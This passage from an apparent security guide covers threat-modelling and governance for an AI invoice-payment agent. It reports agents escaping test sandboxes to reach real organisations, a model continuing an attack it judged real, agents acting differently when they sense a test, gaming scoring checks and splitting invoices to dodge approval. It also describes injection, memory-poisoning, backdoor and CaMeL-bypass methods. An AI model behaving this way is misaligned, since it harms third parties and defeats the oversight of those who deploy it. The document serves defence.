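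Finding no successful attacks is weaker evidence if the judge misses some successes. If it misses one in five, 300 runs with no reported success give an upper bound on the attack success rate of about 1.25% instead of 1%. False alarms distort the results more when attacks rarely work. If 3 of 300 attacks succeed and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the failures, the team will have about 15 false successes mixed in with the three real ones.

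A program should decide the result of a test wherever it can. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check whether the agent had made the harmful tool call, and a model only to judge what the agent told the user. For the invoice agent, the simulated bank's records show where the money went, so only the payment summary needs a model judge. In the 2025 competition, participants could appeal a decision to human experts. These appeals were a useful check, but participants had little reason to appeal when the judge wrongly counted their attack as a success.

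#### Models that behave differently in a test

A model's behaviour in a test can depend on whether its reasoning treats the situation as real. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three models that reached real systems after being told they were in a simulation. One continued its attack even though its written reasoning identified the target as real. The second considered in its reasoning that the target might be real but rejected the possibility, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. The third stopped once its reasoning identified the target as real. Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

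The error can go in either direction. A model that treats everything as fictional may do things in a test that it would refuse to do in real use, and one that recognises a safety test may be more careful than usual. A model may also work towards the scoring method. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that already had the correct answer but carried on for days to satisfy a check they had read about online, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

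The invoice company can reduce the problem by giving the test copy realistic suppliers, amounts and dates, and by leaving the word "test" out of file names. It should also search the agent's logs for remarks about being tested and separately report any runs that contain them.

#### Test environments that are not isolated

In 2026, agents under evaluation reached real outside systems, according to the organisations that ran the tests. OpenAI reported that its models had got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found six in which models had gained unauthorised access to a total of three real organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

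AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which the institute deliberately allowed internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test's scope, some directed at real people. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

All three organisations were testing hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards reduced or switched off, so these numbers don't predict what an invoice agent would do, but the faults in test design apply more widely. Anthropic did not discover the open connection until July, although the earliest incidents dated from April. AISI had no live monitoring of the evaluation itself, so the alert came from its general security monitoring.

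Agents may also have looked for solutions outside the rules because some tasks had no permitted solution. OpenAI's evaluation included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed over an unauthorised channel. AISI found that faulty instructions had led some agents to treat their task as impossible within the rules, though others broke the rules even when they had what they needed. For T8, the invoice company should therefore give the agent an acceptable way to fail, such as reporting that it can't pay the invoice by Friday.

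The test copy needs a mail server that cannot deliver to outside addresses, and passwords that work nowhere else. Before each series of runs, an engineer should try to reach an outside address from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails. Someone with the authority to stop the runs also has to watch them as they happen. The copy should not contain the suppliers' real bank details, so that a mistake in the network settings would not expose them.

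## Ranking the threats and choosing controls

The invoice company can learn from its tests which attacks work on its agent, but not how often anyone will try them. It also can't deal with all eight threats at once, so it needs a way to rank them.

### Why multiplying guesses misleads

A common way to rank threats is to multiply each one's estimated likelihood by its estimated impact. This works for car theft insurers because they can estimate likelihood from a base rate, the share of insured cars stolen each year. Nobody has a base rate for poisoned supplier notes or dishonest data contractors.

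Suppose two members of the team agree that poisoned traces (T3) would cost €100,000. They also agree that the agent will split an invoice to avoid approval (T8) about twice a year, at a cost of €500 each time. (All the company's figures in this section are illustrative.) One of them puts the chance of T3 this year at 1 in 1,000, and the other at 1 in 20:

- T3 at 1 in 1,000: €100,000 × 0.001 = €100 a year
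- T3 at 1 in 20: €100,000 × 0.05 = €5,000 a year
- T8: 2 × €500 = €1,000 a year

T3 ranks below T8 using one person's guess and above it using the other's. Neither person has evidence for their guess, but the finished table would show only a precise amount in euros. If the team multiplies, it should keep the whole range, and a range of €100 to €5,000 doesn't establish which threat ranks higher.

Scores from 1 to 5 hide the same guesses. Multiplying likelihood by impact also produces a number that means very little, because a score of 5 for impact doesn't mean five times the harm of a score of 1. A rare fraud that could close the company (1 × 5) gets the same score as a weekly nuisance (5 × 1).

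Likelihoods can also change quickly. Once a fraudster finds an invoice format that works, the chance of T4 this week could rise from almost zero to almost certain.

### Five questions that need no base rate

The team can compare the threats by asking:

1. Impact: what is the worst that the agent's permissions allow?
2. Attacker access: who could do it, and what would they need first?
3. Evidence of feasibility: has the attack worked on this agent, on a similar one, or only on paper?
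4. Reversibility: could the company undo the harm?
5. Detectability: how soon would someone notice?

Microsoft recommends a similar approach to human approval, with stricter requirements for actions that are hard to reverse or could do a lot of damage.

Sometimes these questions settle the order without any scores. T4 (the hidden instruction) and T5 (the poisoned note) each require only an email and can end in payments to a fraudster, and researchers have made both work on test agents. T5 is harder to notice because weeks may pass between the email and the payment, and harder to undo because the agent may have repeated the false claim in other notes. T5 ranks higher because it is at least as bad as T4 on every question. When two threats are each worse on different questions, the team has to judge which ranks higher and write down the reason.

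### What published counts can establish

Published counts of attacks look like base rates, so it is tempting to use them to fill in the missing likelihoods.

#### Instructions hidden in web pages

Google searched the Common Crawl archive for known indirect prompt injection phrases, used its Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as security articles that quote an injection. The rest included pranks and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files, which Google considered unsophisticated.

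Google's figure of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026 is relative, so it could describe a rise from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Common Crawl also excludes most social media and all private email, and T4 arrives by email.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages per million. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections themselves. The count is a lower bound because the search relied on known phrases and would miss disguised or non-English text.

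The researchers also had 13 models summarise pages that contained injections. Small models followed the injected instructions in 4.2% of runs, large open models in 1.2%, and medium-sized models and closed models in 0.6% each. These rates apply to summaries, so they don't predict how often an agent would make a harmful tool call.

Models obeyed 3.9% of the injections when they received the page as plain text, compared with 1.1% when they received a snapshot that preserved its structure. Plain text removes the clues that a passage was invisible to human readers. The invoice company's PDF plugin also produces plain text, so it may remove similar clues from invoices.

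#### Malicious plugins

Counts of malicious agent skills (packaged extensions) vary widely with the definition. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills. Pattern matching flagged 4,287 as suspicious, and running these in isolation and reviewing the results by hand confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the total. Earlier scans had flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky or 10.7% as critical, without checking whether anyone intended harm.

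Even a count of confirmed malicious skills doesn't measure the number of attackers. One attacker produced 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), 86.3% of 703 malicious skills used the same trick, a fake dependency that the victim had to install first. The paper attributes this to a few large campaigns. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills, but it counted republished copies separately and did not review everything its detectors flagged.

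A count of malicious skills also leaves out benign skills that have more access than they need. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) distinguishes a skill's intent from the access it grants, because an attacker can exploit an honest skill that has too much access. The invoice company should therefore check what its PDF plugin can access, even if it trusts the developer.

#### Flaws in tool software

Counts of software flaws have similar problems. For *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), He, Patel and Wang searched public vulnerability records for MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. The search returned 119 records, but only 24 remained after checking, because many concerned unrelated things abbreviated as MCP, such as chip packaging. A comparable search in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) returned 116 records,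 of which 35 concerned open-source MCP servers. Microsoft's figure for 2025 alone was 99.

He and colleagues found that 21 of the 24 flaws they studied (87.5%) were of high or critical severity, but they caution that the sample is small and depends on what people chose to disclose.

Direct searches for flaws avoid that dependence. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 live MCP servers and found 68 reportable flaws. *Hunt Them All* (Oliveira and Fiser) used AI to search more than 19,000 collections of MCP server code. The first pass flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities, and a second reduced them to about 15,000. The researchers sampled 2,287 of these and confirmed 93, about 4%, as exploitable.

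They then applied the 4% to the 19,000 code collections and estimated that 600 to 1,650 were vulnerable. But the 4% is a share of flagged vulnerabilities, so it should apply to the 15,000 flagged vulnerabilities, which gives about 610 exploitable flaws. Some collections may contain several of these flaws, and the AI may have missed others.

These counts show that attackers and weaknesses exist, which is a good reason to keep T4 and T6 in the register. They don't measure how likely a particular company is to be attacked this year. The invoice company could learn more from its own mailbox by having a clerk review everything the input classifier blocks. If the clerk found three hostile invoices in a year, the true yearly average could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 9, and the count would leave out any the classifier missed.

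### The company's order

The team can now rank the eight threats as they stand before any new controls:

| | Threat | Worst direct harm | Who could cause it | Evidence that it works | Can the company undo it, and how soon would it notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T5: poisoned supplier note | Payments to a fraudster over many weeks | Anyone who can email the agent | Later harmful actions in 15–46% of test runs, depending on the memory system | Money rarely comes back, and false notes may spread for weeks |
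| 2 | T4: instructions in an invoice | Payments to a fraudster | Anyone who can email the agent | Success in 0.5–8.5% of attempts in a public competition, depending on the model | Money rarely comes back; the real supplier eventually complains |
| 3 | T7: misleading approval summary | One fraudulent payment of up to €20,000 | Anyone whose text influences the summary | Microsoft's red team bypassed approval very often | As for T4 |
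| 4 | T6: altered tool description | Contract prices reach an outsider | The plugin's author, or someone who takes over the author's account | Attackers have published malicious plugins | No, and it might never notice |
| 5 | T3: poisoned traces | Fraud or leaks when a trigger appears | The contractor, or suppliers through old emails | 97% leak rate with 100 poisoned examples | It can retrain the model but can't undo a leak, which it might never notice |
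| 6 | T2: downloaded model with a backdoor | As for T3 | The publisher, or someone who replaces the files | Leak rates above 90% after clean fine-tuning | It can replace the model but can't undo a leak |
| 7 | T8: the agent exceeds its authority | An unapproved payment to a genuine supplier | No attacker needed | Agents finished 37.8% of tasks unsafely in one test | Usually, and the ledger shows it |
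| 8 | T1: poisoned web text | As for T3 | Someone who can publish on a very large scale | Separate tests of each part of the attack | As for T2 |

T6 and T7 could reasonably swap places. The company can't take back leaked prices, but only one outside developer writes the plugin, while almost anyone can send an email. T8 may well happen most often, and multiplying likelihood by impact could put it first. It is seventh because the money goes to a supplier the company owes and a clerk can find the split payment. T1 is last because the best evidence suggests that a backdoor complex enough to misdirect payments could take hundreds of thousands of poisoned documents. T1 would move up if a new experiment created such a backdoor with only a few hundred.

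### Five functions of controls

Truong-Le and colleagues sorted the 452 safeguards in their review by function:

| Function | Number of safeguards | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent the attack | 247 (54.6%) | Stop the PDF plugin from updating itself |
| Detect it | 141 (31.2%) | Raise an alert when a payment follows a change of bank details |
| Contain the damage | 48 (10.6%) | Limit each day's payments |
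| Correct what it changed | 14 (3.1%) | Remove a false note and every note derived from it |
| Recover afterwards | 2 (0.4%) | Keep a record that shows which suppliers to warn |

The percentages describe what researchers have written about agents. Companies have used backups and incident plans for decades, so they have more than two recovery controls to choose from. The categories are also uncertain, because the two coders agreed on a safeguard's function 69% of the time before reconciling their work, and the review mentions audit logs under both detection and recovery. Still, prevention and detection together make up 86% of the safeguards, so reclassifying a few would leave most of them in those two categories. This emphasis is a poor match for T5, because false notes can remain after the company has stopped the original attack.

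Few safeguards have strong test results. The review covered 660 pairings of an attack with a safeguard. Researchers had tested 278 of them and shown strong protection in only 32. An untested safeguard may still work, but the company has no published evidence to rely on. The company can more easily check a limit in ordinary software, because an engineer can read the code and try to exceed the limit.

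### Least privilege and default denial

Least privilege means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. The invoice agent, for example, would lose permission to change suppliers' bank details. The same principle applies to users. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* describes advice from specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, to restrict each search to records the user could already open, before the results reach the model. A clerk who isn't allowed to see contract prices then couldn't get them by persuading the agent.

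A company can also keep credentials, such as passwords, away from the agent. In one arrangement that SC Media describes, a separate program adds the credential to the agent's request, but a compromised agent could still write a request that sends the credential to an attacker. In a stricter arrangement, the agent can only choose a tool and fill in a few values, and a separate program makes the call. For example, a payment tool could accept only an invoice number and look up the account itself, so the agent couldn't enter a fraudster's account number.

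Under default denial, a policy check blocks every tool call that no rule explicitly permits. The specialists in the Help Net Security article call this the most critical design pattern for agent security. The rules Yang tested were weak against dangerous actions on subjects they didn't cover. Default denial would block those actions, but it would also block legitimate work that nobody anticipated. The company would have to keep adding permissions, and a permission that is too broad would let the attack through again.

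Default denial would stop the invoice agent from deleting files. It would not stop a bad payment that a rule permits, and the agent needs permission to pay invoices to do its job.

### Separating the three dangerous properties

Another rule limits what a single agent may combine. The Agents Rule of Two, as SC Media explains it, allows an agent at most two of these three properties:

- it processes untrusted input
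- it can access sensitive systems or data
- it can change things outside itself

The invoice agent has all three. The company could split it into two agents. The first would read emails and fill in a form with the invoice number and amount. The second would prepare payments from the forms and never read emails. A form with two numeric fields leaves little room for hidden instructions. Adding a free-text "comments" field would let the supplier's words reach the second agent and undo much of the benefit.

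The rule doesn't make an agent with two properties safe. The reading agent could still enter the wrong amount, so a program would have to compare that amount with the purchase order. SC Media also warns that agents can fail in trials because their owners restrict them too much to be useful. Invoice processing is easy to divide because every invoice needs the same few facts, but an agent that negotiates with suppliers would be much harder to split up.

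### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, splits the work between two models inside one agent. For an invoice payment, it would work like this:

1. The planning model receives the clerk's request and the tool descriptions, but no emails or invoices.
2. It writes a short program that finds the invoices due, extracts the amounts, looks up the suppliers' accounts in the ledger and pays.
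3. When the program needs a fact from an invoice, it sends the document to a second model, which has no tools.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks where the values came from. A rule might require the account number to come from the ledger.

An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a payment to the plan because the planning model never reads the invoice. The instruction could still make the second model return a false amount, so the company also needs rules for step 4.

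#### Measured protection and its gap

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on a standard prompt-injection benchmark while completing a comparable share of tasks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues used five models to test CaMeL on systems in which one agent delegates work to others. Without CaMeL, 12.9% of attacks succeeded. Running each agent on CaMeL separately reduced this to 0.2%.

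An attacker could exploit a gap that the 0.2% figure does not reflect. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents to summarise job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague. An instruction planted in the applicant database did not affect the plans of the first two agents. The coordinating agent then passed the summary, with the instruction inside it, to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole text as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

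The researchers fixed the vulnerability by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, and the measured success rate fell to 0.0%. The invoice company would face the same risk if it split its agent in two and let the reading agent send free-text requests to the paying agent.

These tests used no rules about which data could go into which tool, so they measured only whether an attack could change an agent's plan.

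#### Loss of usefulness

The version with separate channels completed fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the loss as modest for the strongest models and larger for weaker ones. In a small test of separate CaMeL agents, GPT-5.2 resisted all five attacks and answered as many ordinary queries correctly as before, but five attacks are too few to establish much.

A planner that can't read emails will also struggle with tasks whose next step depends on an email. If a supplier explains that one invoice replaces two earlier ones, the agent may have to stop and ask a clerk. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the plans use a restricted form of Python, which makes it hard to prove in advance where data will go.

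CaMeL would do little against T6, because the planning model treats tool descriptions as trusted input. It would offer some protection against a backdoor whose trigger arrives in an invoice, since that trigger wouldn't reach the planning model, but a trigger in the clerk's own request would.

Around mid-2026, SC Media reported that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL, naming Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot's agent among others. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues were still testing it on research benchmarks. A vendor may have adopted it since SC Media's report, so the company should ask, but it shouldn't rely on being able to buy it ready-made.

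### What the €20,000 limit covers

The company already has one strong containment control, the payment tool's daily limit. It works the same way whether the agent is acting on a backdoor, a false note or a hidden instruction. If nobody stops the agent for D days, the largest possible direct loss is:

€20,000 × D

The limit therefore caps the company's direct payment losses even from attacks it hasn't thought of, and the company can reduce them further by noticing fraud sooner. The cap works only if the agent can't change the limit, reset the total or reach the bank another way. If the limit resets at midnight, €40,000 can leave within a few minutes, just before and after the reset. A rolling 24-hour total would prevent this. The tool must also count payments in progress, or two simultaneous requests could both be approved and together exceed the limit.

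The limit doesn't prevent data leaks, because one email could contain every contract price. It also doesn't prevent all the harm from a false ledger entry. Suppose the agent changes a supplier's account number and a clerk later pays that supplier €80,000 by hand. The money goes to the fraudster without passing through the agent's payment tool. An attacker could also use up the day's €20,000 limit and leave honest suppliers unpaid.

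The limit also wouldn't meet the standard the company might set for itself, that the agent must never send more than €1,000 to an account no employee has approved. The company needs other controls for that.

### Choosing the controls

The order of work need not follow the ranking exactly, since one cheap change may reduce several threats. The company might choose:

| Control | Main function | Threats it reduces | Cost or remaining weakness |
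|---|---|---|---|
| Only staff can change bank details, after phoning a number already on file | Prevent | T1–T5, T7 | About 2.5 hours a month for 10 changes; a clerk can still make a mistake |
| The payment tool accepts only an invoice number and looks up the account and the amount on the purchase order | Prevent | T1–T5, T7 | Purchase orders have to be correct |
| A rolling €20,000 limit that the agent can't change | Contain | Direct payment loss from T1–T5 and T7 | No effect on leaks |
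| Default denial, with emails only to addresses that staff have approved | Contain | Leaks from T1–T6 | An approved supplier could still receive another supplier's prices |
| No automatic plugin updates, and a review of every change to a tool description | Prevent | T6 | Security fixes arrive later |
| Notes record their source and expire after 90 days | Prevent and correct | T5 | The agent loses some useful history |
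| The approval screen shows the original invoice and the actual payment details | Detect | T7 | The approver can still be careless |
| Approval depends on the total paid per invoice | Prevent | T8 | The agent may find another way around the rule |
| Software compares every trace with the original records | Detect | T3 | A fraud that fooled a clerk would still match |
| A nightly copy of the ledger that the agent can't reach | Correct | False ledger entries from T1–T5 | Entries made since the last copy |

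The controls overlap for T4 and T5, but the company shouldn't multiply their failure rates unless it has measured how often they fail together. Restricting changes to bank details should come first because it affects six of the eight threats and takes only a few hours a month. It would also bring the company close to its €1,000 standard, since the agent could then pay only accounts that an employee has entered.

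The team should rank the threats again once the controls work. T4 and T5 would rank lower, although a dishonest supplier with an approved account could still try to overcharge. T6 would probably move to the top, because the payment controls don't affect leaks and the agent can still both search contracts and send email. The company could reduce T6 further by blocking email in any run that has searched the contract store, but a clerk would then have to answer suppliers' questions about prices.

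## Turning the analysis into a governance plan

The invoice company has ranked its threats and chosen ten controls, but nobody has agreed to build them, test them or take responsibility for the harm they don't prevent. A governance plan assigns these responsibilities by turning each row of the threat register into a commitment that someone can check.

### From register row to commitment

For each row, the team takes six steps:

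1. Name an owner, one person with the authority and budget to put the control in place.
2. Write down the required control precisely enough that an engineer could tell whether it exists.
3. State the evidence that would show it works, such as a test result or a log.
4. Set a threshold, meaning a result that blocks deployment.
5. Name the person entitled to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place.
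6. Set a date on which that person must look at the entry again.

The owner should not also accept the risk, because someone who has promised a launch date has a reason to call the remaining risk small. The company could use the worst direct loss to determine who may accept a risk. Suppose a finance manager may accept up to €20,000, the finance director up to €100,000, and only the board anything larger (all the company's figures and dates in this section are illustrative). The payment tool can send at most €20,000 a day. If an exercise shows that staff take three days to notice a fraud, the worst loss is €60,000 and the finance director decides, but if they take six days, it is €120,000 and the board decides. Leaked contract prices have no obvious value in euros, so the managing director decides whether to accept that risk.

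The right threshold depends on the kind of control. A payment tool that accepts only invoice numbers should never accept an account number, so one failure means a bug and should block the release. A model or classifier will sometimes fail, so its threshold has to be a rate. The threshold should also specify the number of runs and who writes the attacks, because a team can get zero successful attacks just by testing very little.

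### Dividing the duties

A duty should go to whoever can change the thing that might fail. Responsibility for poisoning therefore falls mostly on those who control training data, and responsibility for tool permissions falls on the organisation that deploys the agent:

| | Model developer | Agent builder | Deploying organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data (T1–T3) | Screens the data and records its origin | Does the same for any data it fine-tunes on | Asks for the records, and limits the agent if there are none |
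| Hostile emails and notes (T4, T5) | Trains the model to give outside text less weight | Builds narrow tools and records the source of each note | Decides which credentials the agent gets |
| Altered tool descriptions (T6) | Little direct control | Fixes plugin versions and reviews changes | Decides which plugins to allow |
| Misleading approvals (T7) | Little direct control | Shows the original document to the approver | Gives approvers enough time, and checks their decisions |
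| Agent exceeds its authority (T8) | Trains and tests the model for rule-breaking | Enforces limits in software | Sets goals that the agent can meet within the rules |

The invoice company appears in all three columns because it fine-tuned the model, built the agent and uses it, so it can't pass responsibility for T3 to anyone else. Its contract can require the data contractor to list every edit, but the company still has to check that list.

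A duty in the table counts as a control only if the other party has accepted it. The publisher of a free model has promised the company nothing, so the plan shouldn't list "publisher screens its training data" as a control. It should record that nobody has accepted the duty and name the company's own control that makes up for it, in this case a payment tool that looks up the account itself. With a paid vendor, the company can write the duty into a contract, along with a requirement that the vendor give notice before changing the model.

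### What six cyber agencies advise

In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on AI agents. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's analysis, counts more than 100 recommendations in its 30 pages. ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks into five groups:

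- privilege risks, where an agent has more access than its task needs, like the invoice agent's permission to edit bank details
- design and configuration risks, such as a plugin that updates itself
- behaviour risks, where the agent does something nobody intended or an attacker manipulates it, which covers T4 and T8
- structural risks, where a fault spreads through the connections between agents, tools and data
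- accountability risks, where nobody can establish why the agent acted as it did

The guidance covers training-data poisoning only briefly, under behaviour, so it helps more with T4 to T8 than with T1 to T3.

The agencies recommend threat modelling before deployment, using current catalogues such as those from OWASP and MITRE. They warn that these catalogues concentrate on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. That warning is partly out of date, because it refers to OWASP's list for language-model applications, while the guidance's own reading list includes OWASP's newer list for agents. To find problems that no catalogue contains, the agencies suggest System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety-engineering method for finding harm that arises from interactions between parts of a system. This method doesn't require an attacker, so it would suit T8.

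They also advise organisations to give an agent little access at first and extend it in steps. Organisations should use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw that access.

### Whether an agent should pay invoices at all

The agencies' strictest advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They conclude that organisations should assume agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. They also warn that existing evaluations may be sensitive to small differences in wording and capture only part of real use, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". They advise organisations to consider other solutions, including dropping a low-value process altogether. If most suppliers could send invoices as structured data, an ordinary program could match the invoices with purchase orders without exposing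 a language model to attack.

Singapore's government takes a more permissive view. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's media and technology regulator, IMDA, describes an agent that works alone and needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount. The invoice agent already works this way. IMDA argues that people can't continuously oversee every agent once there are many, and that approvers who try may start to trust the agent too readily.

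IMDA's example of wider use is Dayos, an automation company that put an agent in charge of its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos saved $121,000 a year in licence fees.

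The case study gives no error rates, and the scoring overlooks some consequences that can't be undone. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, so the agent handles them alone and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. If a password goes to the wrong person, the company can cancel it but can't undo what that person read in the meantime. The invoice company should ask whether it could undo an action's consequences as well as the action itself.

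The joint guidance is also less absolute than the word "only" suggests. It recommends human approval and agreement among several agents for high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if agents never took such actions. It concludes that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks, which implies that they may later move on to riskier ones. The agencies were also thinking particularly of critical infrastructure and defence, where a mistake can do more damage than an overpaid invoice. Mayer Brown suggests weighing the recommendations against business priorities and risk tolerance.

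The restriction is a reasonable starting point, and the case for it is strongest where the agent can release money without approval. Read strictly, it would rule out even drafting payments, because that involves sensitive contract prices and bank details. If the invoice company goes ahead, it should record the decision as a departure from the agencies' advice and have the managing director sign the record.

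### Binding duties and voluntary standards

#### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets out the clearest legal duty on poisoning. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data ("data poisoning") and on pre-trained components ("model poisoning"). These terms closely match T3 and T2.

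The duty does not apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. One reason was that technical standards were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish them. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply.

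The invoice agent is probably not high-risk, although a lawyer should confirm this. Annex III covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring of individuals, and paying suppliers is not on the list. The 2026 regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that describe what outside assessors are competent to assess, which doesn't make every agent high-risk.

Article 55, which the postponement does not affect, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Only a small number of providers of the most advanced models fall into this category, according to the European Commission's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page. These providers must test their models, including with simulated attacks, and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect their models against cyberattacks and, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* sets out, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and,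 where appropriate, national authorities. Article 55 doesn't give the invoice company a right to inspect anyone's training data, and it may not cover the open-weight model the company downloaded.

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in both articles and argue that lawyers and machine-learning researchers need to align their terms. A company can't yet look up how much protection against poisoning counts as "appropriate".

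The Act already requires organisations that use AI, including the invoice company, to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Training the approver to recognise a misleading payment summary would help the company meet this duty and reduce T7.

#### Frameworks the company can choose to follow

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, groups the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The company's plan already fits them. Naming owners falls under govern, the register under map, the tests under measure, and the controls under manage.

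NIST's guidance specific to agents is mostly unfinished. (Its recent documents use "super intelligence" for AI, because a presidential order of September 2026 requires the term in US federal agencies.) The status of the main pieces in late 2026 was:

- Control overlays are ready-made selections of security controls for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page lists planned overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but no draft of either.
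- A draft update of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, with a new index of attacks on agents, came out on 9 November. NIST (2026) invited comments until 18 December.
- Ten principles for managing agents' identities came out in October. They call for access that is minimal, temporary and revocable, and for logs that the agent can't alter. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten, and a practical guide is still to come.
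- NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents exceed their authority. Its definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it covers T8 but not T4.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and an outside auditor can certify compliance. Certification is voluntary, and it shows that the organisation has a process for managing risks, not that its agent would resist a hostile invoice. Singapore's framework is also voluntary, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide.

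| | Binding on the invoice company? | What the plan can take from it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, staff training | Yes | Training for clerks and approvers |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Probably not, and not before December 2027 | A list of attacks to cover, including both kinds of poisoning |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No, only on certain model developers | A question for the publisher: does this apply to you? |
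| Joint guidance of the six agencies | No | Staged autonomy and named risk owners |
| NIST's framework and agent work | No | Requirements for the agent's credentials and logs |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | A routine for audits and reviews |
| Singapore's framework | No | Factors for deciding how much autonomy to allow |

A voluntary standard can become binding through a contract, for example if a large customer demands ISO certification. The joint guidance has no legal force, but Mayer Brown expects it to influence regulators.

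### Three complete entries

The plan needs an entry for every threat. Those for T3, T4 and T7 might read as follows, with real names in place of the job titles:

| | T3: poisoned traces | T4: instructions in an invoice | T7: misleading approval summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The engineer who runs fine-tuning | The head of finance systems | The accounts payable manager |
| Required control | Software compares all 5,000 traces with the original emails and payment records before training | Only staff can change bank details, and the payment tool accepts only an invoice number | The approval screen shows the original invoice, the actual payment and the account that staff confirmed |
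| Evidence | The comparison report, a reading of 290 random traces by someone outside the fine-tuning team, and a scripted test of the payment controls | 300 runs with 30 hostile emails, half of them new, and an engineer's attempts to get around the payment tool | 20 false requests spread over four months, and the time taken for each approval |
| Blocks deployment | Any unexplained change to an action or account number, or any trace without an original | One payment to an account no employee approved, or attempted fraud by the agent in more than 5% of runs | One false request approved, or a typical approval time under 15 seconds |
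| Residual risk | A fraud that fooled a clerk at the time would match the records, and a hidden trigger could still cause a leak | An approved supplier could bill for goods it never delivered | The approver could still miss up to about 14% of such requests |
| Who may accept it | The managing director, because of possible leaks | The finance director, for up to €60,000 | The finance director, for up to €60,000 |
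| Review date | 1 March 2027, or before any retraining if that is sooner | 1 March 2027 | 1 June 2027 |

The T4 entry has separate thresholds for the model and the payment tool. The model's threshold is 5% because the model will sometimes follow a hidden instruction. The payment tool should still block any resulting payment, so its threshold is zero.

The 14% for T7 is the 95% upper bound if the approver rejects all 20 false requests (1 − 0.05^(1/20)). Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 requests, or about a year at five a month. The finance director may decide not to wait that long, but should see the figure before signing.

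### Releasing the agent in stages

The agent already pays invoices of up to €5,000 without approval, so the company would have to take that permission away and restore it in steps:

| Stage | What the agent may do | To move up | To move back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoices and draft payments, with no access to the payment tool | 1,000 drafts with no more errors than clerks make, and no blocking result for T3 or T4 | Switch the agent off if it sends data to an unapproved address |
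| 2 | Submit payments, each of which a person must approve | Four months with all 20 false requests rejected | One false request approved, or approvals that typically take under 15 seconds |
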